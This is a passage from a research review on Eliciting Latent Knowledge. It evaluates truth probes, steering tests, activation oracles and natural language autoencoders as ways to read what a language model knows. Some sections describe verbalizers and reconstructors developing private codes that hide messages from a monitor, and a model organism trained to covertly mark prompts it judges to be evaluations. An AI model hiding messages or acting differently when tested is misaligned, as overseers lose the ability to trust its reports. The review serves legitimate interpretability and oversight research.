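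The random sequence rules out the explanation that the push raises or lowers every word's score alike. A direction also can't easily pass by promoting one particular answer, because the same direction has to work for Latvia, France and every other country in the dataset. *MechELK* has neither protection, since it finds a new direction for each question and tracks only the correct answer.

But the direction might promote country names in general. If "Latvia" and "Estonia" both have a difference of 0.8 and a random word has 0.3, the measured effect is still 0.5, even though the push doesn't favour the true answer. Comparing the correct country with a plausible wrong one would settle this. A direction that makes the model more confident in what it was already going to write could also pass the test, because the correct country usually starts out far more probable than a random word.

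The test also checks only whether the effect differs from zero, not its sign, and the averages in the table use absolute values. A probe whose "true" direction makes correct words *less* probable would therefore count as a success.

TTPD shows that a causal effect guarantees little about a probe's answers. Its effect is nearly as large as sAwMIL's, but TTPD classifies statements less accurately and transfers less well to other datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that its direction is causally relevant but noisy. Even sAwMIL loses accuracy on new subjects. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a version trained on cities scores 0.96 on other statements about cities but only 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word meanings.

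Applying this control to ELK would require knowing which word is correct, so researchers can't run it directly on cases that people can't judge.

### A verdict that never changes the answer

Steering tests for an effect on the output, so it may reject a probe that reads accurate information the model doesn't act on. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe what may be such a case. They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter language model a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had a single change of meaning that made them invalid. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%.

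A linear probe on the same model's activations reached an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures that were absent from its training. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Some of this success doesn't come from checking the logic. A probe on activations from the conclusion alone still scored 0.817, perhaps because negating a sentence often makes it sound odd. The evidence for logic checking is stronger when invalid conclusions keep the same words but swap two roles, because removing the premises then reduces the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592.

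The model's margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, separates valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without any probe. But every margin is positive, and the average is 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answers YES. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures raises accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raise it about as much, to 81.4%.

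Villuri and colleagues changed the prompts and the threshold applied to the output, but did not intervene on the activations. They acknowledge that their evidence about probes is correlational. It therefore remains unknown whether the direction the probe reads causes the differences in the margin.

Whether the model *uses* the information depends partly on what counts as its output. If only the answer counts, it would probably still be YES after swapping activations between two of these prompts. A test that requires the model to use the information would then reject a probe that classifies 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

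The requirement is easier to meet if the output includes probabilities. Suppose the margin is 3.4 on a valid conclusion and 2.5 on an invalid one. The model gives YES a probability of about 97% in the first case and 92% in the second. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is 1.31. If it ignored validity and had a margin of 2.95 both times, YES would get 95% both times and the average loss would be 1.53. Information about validity lowers the loss without changing the answer, so it could count as used under the definition that compares losses. Including probabilities in the output seems the better choice for language models, because their initial training scores the probabilities they assign.

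Even so, some of the information the probe reads doesn't appear in the margin. The gap between their AUCs is 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gap is larger on a task about following short paths through a grid, where the smallest model's margin has an AUC of 0.587 and the probe has one of 0.704. The probe's extra accuracy might come from a verdict that the model computes but doesn't pass on, or from the probe combining clues that the model never combines.

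A probe can be useful whether or not the model uses the information it reads. The 4-billion-parameter model gave 82 wrong answers on the logic task, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). Someone guarding a diamond would want those corrections. Under Paul Christiano's narrow definition of knowledge, a probe that relies on information the model doesn't use isn't eliciting knowledge, but its warnings could still be true.

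The best argument for requiring that the predictor use a probed representation concerns cases nobody can check. If the predictor relies on a representation to predict well, training favors keeping that representation accurate, including on scenes that people don't understand. Training doesn't do this for an unused representation, so its accuracy on labelled cases is weaker evidence that it is accurate on others. I would trust a probe further from its training data if there were evidence of use, but I wouldn't disregard a probe that lacked it.

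A test can also reject a probe because of how the experimenter asks for the answer. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin under one order of the options had an AUC of 0.03, almost perfectly backwards. Villuri and colleagues think the model's verdict is intact but attached to the wrong letter. If so, pushing towards "valid" would presumably make the wrong letter more probable. A test that requires the correct answer to become more probable would then reject an accurate probe, while the test in *The Trilemma of Truth*, which counts an effect in either direction, could accept it.

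### Whose belief the probe reads

A probe can also read a representation that the model uses but that encodes someone's opinion rather than the truth. This problem came up early in work on CCS. CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. Researchers hoped that only truth would fit this pattern.

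Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can also satisfy CCS's two conditions. Suppose each prompt says whether Alice thinks the answer is yes or no. A probe that outputs 1 for the statement that agrees with Alice and 0 for the other satisfies both conditions perfectly, however often Alice is wrong. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. They predicted that later unsupervised methods would also struggle to distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character knows. Canavan and colleagues' results support that prediction, since a character who agreed with a random solution misled most methods.

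A causal test doesn't remove the confusion, because representations of people's opinions help a language model predict what those people write. Suppose a model is given a story in which a thief has put a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera and taken the diamond. A guard who sees only the camera footage is about to write in the log, and later the owner will open the vault. The model might have one variable for the guard's belief, which determines what the guard writes, and another for the diamond's location, which determines what the owner finds. It would use both variables because each improves its predictions.

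Suppose a probe has learned to read the guard's belief, because the guards in its training stories were always right. It falsely answers "safe". An experimenter replaces the variable for the guard's belief with its value from a story where the guard knows about a theft. The guard now writes that someone has stolen the diamond, and the probe's answer changes to "stolen". The probe passes the test because it depends on a representation the model uses and its answer changes in the expected direction.

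A comparison with random words wouldn't help, because the change makes "stolen" more probable in the log and leaves "elephant" alone. The experimenter needs to look at outputs that depend on the fact and not on the opinion:

| What the experimenter changes | What the guard writes | What the owner finds | Probe for the guard's belief | Probe for the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's belief | Changes | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
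| The diamond's location | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |

This works because someone in the story eventually finds out what happened to the diamond. If nobody does, for example because the theft stays hidden behind a screen, tracking the diamond may not help the model predict the text. The same problem arises outside stories when nobody who wrote the training text knew the fact.

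Later findings on what truth probes read are mixed. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that they may track the model's own beliefs, which can be wrong. It trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and found that their readings on the model's own answers helped predict when the model would take an answer back. This is fairly good news for ELK, which aims to report what the model believes.

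*Believe It or Not* (2025) examined models given false facts, either through further training or in the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes rated the false facts as true in both cases. A system prompt stating that the model had been trained on false facts weakened this effect more when the false fact came from a prompt than from training. A high probe reading can therefore reflect either a belief instilled by training or a claim in the prompt.

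A probe's readings can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe may be tracking which answer the model is committed to defending, and that commitment would affect the model's output as much as a belief would.

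Some evidence suggests that opinion and truth have separate directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied false statements that people in an earlier era believed. It used a probe to distinguish these from statements that people of that era would have rejected, and the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. An experimenter could therefore push along one direction with little change along the other, as the test with the guard requires. But the paper warns that its truth probe may be tracking how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

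*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines the target more precisely. A model's default belief is the answer its usual assistant persona gives consistently over five samples when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers then have the model play a character who contradicts that answer, and check whether a probe still recovers the default belief. They keep only questions the assistant answers correctly, to show that the model has the knowledge it is contradicting. This is a good test of whether a probe confuses the model's beliefs with a character's. But the assistant is also a role the model learned in training, and the test by design covers only facts the model will state openly in that role.

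## Language models that answer questions about another model's activations

Each question needs its own linear probe, but an ELK reporter should answer any question asked in words. Some researchers have trained language models to do roughly this by giving them another model's activations and a question as input. These models, called activation verbalizers, are the closest existing systems to an ELK reporter, and they can reason about the activations far better than a linear probe can.

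### How an activation oracle works

The best-known design comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, the target model, which plays the predictor's part. Putting a question to the oracle takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer, one vector for each token (a word or part of a word).
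2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer's number, a placeholder for each vector, and the question. The placeholder is a question mark, so a prompt about three tokens of a film review might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

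If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded vector, step 3 replaces h with

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|,

where |h| is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore never sees how long v was, and an intervention that only lengthens or shortens an activation can't change its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about a conversation in which the target model has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, for example whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the text that produced the activations. People or programs already have the answers to all of these, so this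 is the kind of training that is a concern in ELK, training on easy questions in the hope of good answers to hard ones.

### Recovering what the text doesn't contain

For ELK, the most relevant results are about information that isn't in the input. In the game Taboo, a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models fine-tuned to play this game, each with its own word. They recorded activations from prompts that failed to get a model to reveal its word, then asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle's training had included activations only from the original model, not from any fine-tuned version.

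In another test, the target model had learned invented biographies of 100 people. The input gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for copies without the training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the biographical knowledge was fragile even in the target models. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

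A correct answer is weaker evidence that a verbalizer read the activations if it would have given the same answer anyway. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked this for models with secret words by counting how often a verbalizer named each word when the model was hiding a different one. Such mistakes were rare for most words, but for one family of models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models hiding something else. Naming "book" correctly was therefore poor evidence that the verbalizer had read the word from the activations.

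### Text inversion

Suppose a language model reads the SmartVault's log, and the latest entry says that Osei entered the vault at 2:10 and unlocked the case. The model has learned from earlier training that Osei is a guard who cleans the cases at night. The log doesn't mention this. An oracle without that training might then handle the question "Has someone stolen the diamond?" as follows:

1. The target model's activations encode the words of the entry, because the model needs them to predict what comes next.
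2. The oracle recovers from the activations that somebody entered the vault at night and unlocked the case.
3. It applies what it knows about people who do this, and answers yes.

The oracle doesn't have to write the entry out, since step 2 can happen entirely inside the network. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and uses it to explain many of the oracles' apparent successes. An oracle is trained mostly to predict tokens near an activation, and so to recover the text.

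A causal dependence test does not catch this, just as it did not catch the earlier reporter that overlooked the guard. If an experimenter replaces the activations with those from an entry in which Osei checks the temperature, the oracle recovers the new entry and answers no. The oracle passes the test, although its original answer was false and the target model had enough information to determine that.

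An inverting oracle resembles both of the bad reporters that a dependence test was supposed to catch, because it draws its own conclusions from the same text that a person could read. It is also a copy of the target, so once it has the text, it can repeat most of the target's reasoning and usually reach the same answer. This makes it hard to expose on ordinary questions. Their answers differ when the target has learned something that the oracle hasn't, as with Osei, or when the target has been computing something that the text doesn't call for.

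### Answering without the activations

An obvious check is how well a model does with the text alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this check on a benchmark that earlier work on verbalizers had used. They define privileged information as information that one can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. The benchmark gives the target a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name something related to it, such as its currency.

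They tested two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training, and counts as correct if the answer appears after inserting it at any layer. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the model to answer questions about activations, and activation oracles are an extension of it. The baseline was the same model with no activations, only the input text and the question. Average accuracy over six kinds of question was:

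| Method | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Ministral (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither verbalizer did better on average than a model that never saw the activations. Success on this benchmark therefore can't show that a verbalizer has found anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then carried out text inversion and question answering as separate steps. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction, including its mistakes, to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the questions. This two-step method also averaged 0.64. LIT did better on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 to 0.76), and worse on others.

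This shows that inversion would be enough to get LIT's scores, but not that LIT uses inversion. A verbalizer that read facts about currencies from the target's activations would get the same scores, because the two models store the same facts.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues gave the models different knowledge. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite drink. In one version the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. In a second they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up both the people and the attributes. Later they also taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT's accuracy with Llama was:

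| What the target model had learned | What the verbalizer had learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attributes | Nothing about these people | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing about these people | 3.5% |
| Made-up attributes | Nothing about these people | 0% |
| Made-up attributes | Made-up attributes | 24% |
| Nothing about these people | Made-up attributes | 27% |

The drop from 33% to 3.5% suggests that most of the first score reflected guesses based on the name. When the target had learned the shuffled attributes, the verbalizer's answers fit the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones.

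The last two rows are more worrying. In the last row, the target didn't know the facts, so a verbalizer that only reported the target's knowledge would have scored zero. The tested verbalizer scored about as well as it did when the target knew them.

The size of that last result should be treated with caution. The experiment's larger dataset had at most ten possible values for each attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of values could score 10% or more by guessing. A linear probe trained on the informed target's activations averaged just 25%, so those activations may have contained little readable information about the attributes. But guessing a plausible value for a person the target has no information about is still the failure that matters here, because someone relying on the verbalizer would mistake the guess for the target's knowledge.

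Karvonen and colleagues' oracles scored 14% on a shuffled dataset. This is more encouraging, because they hadn't been trained on facts about these people either, and shuffling makes the name useless as a clue. The two groups used different versions of the dataset, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that broader training helps a verbalizer read some knowledge it doesn't have itself. Most of the answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

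### Questions that the text shouldn't answer

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce inversion by changing the training questions. A separate language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, the question might be why the target is about to abandon an approach that the first part still seems to support.

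Bauer and colleagues also released AObench, a set of evaluations meant to resist text inversion and penalise vague or invented answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the new questions alone raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. Doubling the strength of the injected activations raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. They call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still frequently invent details.

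Cutting the text in two doesn't fully remove the confound. The oracle started as a copy of the target and still has nearly the same weights, so if it recovers the first part of the reasoning, it can continue the reasoning as the target would. This can make a question easy for the oracle even if a person who read the first part would find it hard to answer.

A text-only baseline helps here too. When asked why the target was about to backtrack, an oracle given only the last activation scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. Given the last 50, it scored 2.10, better than the baseline, which was the original model given the full text. This suggests the oracle used something beyond the text, but it had also been trained to answer questions of this kind, and the baseline model hadn't. A fairer baseline would get the same training with text in place of activations, as one of Li and colleagues' baselines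 did.

An oracle's written answers can also make it look worse than it is. On a question about flattery in a model's reasoning, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tends to answer "No" to everything. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from cases without it, with an AUC of 0.83. A causal dependence test that recorded only the written answer would show no dependence in such an oracle.

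An oracle's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an oracle what answer a model was going to give, and it was right in 2 of 16 cases. When asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" about the same activations, it was right in 11. The paper concludes that a negative result from an oracle means little unless the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer. But random guessing between two options would get 11 or more right about one time in ten, so this control is not strong.

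Sampling several answers to the same question and keeping only those that agree filters out wild guesses. In the secret-word game, an oracle in Bauer and colleagues' tests was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained and 94.3% of those answers were right. This method would not filter out the mistake about Osei, since an oracle that infers a theft from an open case will probably do so all ten times.

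### A word the oracle learns not to say

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles performed worse when trained on activations from the model they would audit. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. They compared these oracles with a base oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B.

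The effect was clearest for copies that were trained only on the game and gave hints. The base oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy hiding the same word did so 35% of the time. Accepting near misses such as close synonyms raised the figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

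The information had reached the oracle, since linear probes could still find the word in its activations when it didn't output the word. The suppression appeared in the later layers, where the oracle forms its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in the activations behind every training question but was almost never the answer.

If that is right, it is a problem for ELK, where the natural plan is to train the reporter on the predictor itself. A reporter trained on a predictor that always tracks tampering could learn to ignore tampering if none of the training questions are about it.

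A dependence test may not reveal the blind spot. Suppose the oracle trained on a "leaf" model wrongly answers "tree" for that model but correctly answers "moon" for a "moon" model. Swapping the two models' activations changes the answer, so the oracle passes the test even though it is wrong about the one model it was trained on.

### Rebuilding the activation from the explanation

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder in 2026. Unlike an oracle, it doesn't need questions with known answers for its training. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description. After a first stage that imitates summaries from another model, training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true.

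Reconstruction can't rule out text inversion and may encourage it. The target's activations are fully determined by its weights and the text so far, so a reconstructor able to run the target model could rebuild an activation exactly from a description that only quoted the text. A person who already had the text would learn nothing new from that description.

The reconstruction score also doesn't test individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a difference of more than 0.05 when changed. Rewording the explanations did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined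 the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

The 2% is a lower bound. When a topic was known to be in the activation, a similar check detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. It paired true accounts of an activation with versions that contained one false claim. The false versions identified the right activation 94.9% of the time, and the true accounts 95.0%. In direct comparisons between the two, the true account won 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

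Dingeto also found a more troubling way to pass, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. This happened in all five runs of standard training in small artificial worlds, where the true content of every activation is known. For instance, a verbalizer might write that a lamp is green whenever the thief is tall. The reconstructor learns this convention, so the reconstruction depends on the false statement about the lamp. To detect such codes, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

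The Alignment Research Center had worried that a reporter would hide messages in its answers if training rewarded it for helping a second model guess the predictor's activations. The private codes come from toy models and don't involve a human simulator, but they show that ordinary training can produce such messages without anyone designing them.

### Better reconstruction and more invention

Removing a true claim from an explanation hurts reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the inventors of these autoencoders expected training to reduce the number of false claims. It didn't in their experiments. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three models and found the reverse effect. As the reconstructions improved, an index that combines unsupported claims with bad writing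 went up, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

The explanations became more useful at the same time. For four released autoencoders, a judge shown only the explanation classified the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, yet 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave a performer's real name. The explanation correctly described the text as giving someone's real name but supplied three wrong names.

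Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source text doesn't back it up. This is reasonable for names but a poor fit for ELK. If a model reads the log and infers that Osei is cleaning the case, an explanation that mentions the cleaning counts as confabulation, because the cleaning isn't in the log. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish invented details from latent knowledge.

They also identify information that the usual reward ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly narrows it to the first two. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, and the average is again 2. In general, the lowest average error for a guess of length 1 is

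2 − 2|μ|,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Information that leaves μ where it was earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the explanation now helps by ruling out (0, 1). On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording that helps to predict the activation.

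More training does not reliably improve explanations of a model's activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether explanations reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show that the model made something up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but extended training lowered some of them.

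Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, address invented details by making text inversion explicit. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation, and extra training rewards it for keeping the gist, details and proper nouns. A second model, which is not given the activation, answers questions from the reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1, the best version scored 0.62 on questions about the source text, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle.

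This makes mistakes easier to trace, because anyone can check whether an error was already in the reconstruction. Its use for ELK is limited, though, because it recovers information people already have. A pipeline like this will probably miss that Osei is a guard, since it is trained to reproduce the log, which doesn't say so.

### Training the model that is being read

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, adds small linear heads during the target model's training that must predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalizer was correct only 44% to 46% of the time. A separate probe was more useful, scoring true claims above false ones with an AUC of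 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the heads.

Dingeto also let an adversary edit explanations to make them false while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty that the false content would otherwise have caused. The probe still detected the false explanations with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on an ordinary model did no better than chance.

Training with RECAP requires the correct values of the chosen facts, so covert thefts are a problem for it as well. RECAP also changes what it means to find a fact in the activations, because the heads reward the target for storing the fact whether or not the target's predictions rely on it. A probe may therefore read a variable that the target keeps only for the heads.

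### What each control rules out

A text-only baseline is the easiest control to run, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes one. An AI agent reads a transcript and predicts whether a change to the prompt would alter the target model's behaviour. Some agents can also consult an oracle, an autoencoder or a list of active features up to five times. The paper credits a tool only with the improvement over an agent that has the transcript alone.

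Beating this baseline rules out a verbalizer that merely matches a reader of the text, but it doesn't show how the verbalizer reached any particular answer. If the text is enough to answer 60% of the questions and the verbalizer gets 65% right, it could be inverting the text on all but 5% of the questions. Failing to beat the baseline doesn't prove inversion either, since an honest verbalizer can't do better where the text already settles the answers.

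A stricter test uses a target and an oracle that have learned different facts. If the target has learned that Osei is a guard and the oracle hasn't, an inverting oracle reports a theft and an honest one doesn't. The reverse case is just as useful. If only the oracle has learned about Osei, an honest report on the target shouldn't mention cleaning. Li and colleagues suggest a further version for future work, in which researchers collect inputs that the two models answer differently and check whether the target's activations shift the verbalizer away from its own answer.

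That would show that the answer depends on something specific to the target, but this could be the target's forthcoming reply rather than its belief. An oracle that reads only the forthcoming reply will give answers that match the target's beliefs whenever the target is candid, but it will answer "safe" if the target is about to write "safe" while representing that the diamond is gone. A mismatch also does not rule out an oracle that extracts from the activations the fact that Osei is a guard and then does the rest of the reasoning itself.

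The third control keeps the recoverable text the same and changes something else, much like comparing two states of the vault with identical footage. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three models that hide different words. The models get the same text, but the verbalizer, which was not trained on any of them, gives three different answers, which text inversion can't explain. Karvonen and colleagues similarly subtracted the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt. From the difference, the oracle could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

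Both experiments change the whole model. For ELK, it would be better to change a single variable, for example by replacing the target's representation of Osei's job with its representation of a stranger's job. The experimenter would need to know where that variable is, use a strong inverter to check that the log recovered from the activations is the same before and after the change, and check that the target's own output changes as it should.

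| Control | Reader it excludes | Readers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | One that adds nothing to the text on average | One that inverts the text on most questions; one that reasons from hidden variables |
| Mismatch in knowledge | One that answers from what it already knew | One that reads the target's next words; one that reads premises and infers the rest |
| Hidden variable changed, text kept the same | One that sees only the text, including a human simulator | One that infers the rest from the changed variable; one that responds to the variable in the wrong way |

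Most of these experiments use secrets that stay the same for a given model, such as a hidden word, but a vault predictor's knowledge of tampering would vary from scene to scene. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to the vault case in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign's presence or absence gives a label for each prompt, and a verbalizer built on the original model has no information about what the sign means.

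Donnelly and colleagues recorded activations before the sign appeared and asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They also tried ten linear probes and a method that translates activations into likely words. None of these methods reliably recovered the label. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case in several respects, since the model relies on conspicuous signs that a prompt is a test question. An oracle that only reconstructed the text from the activations might have been expected to pick up some of those signs too.
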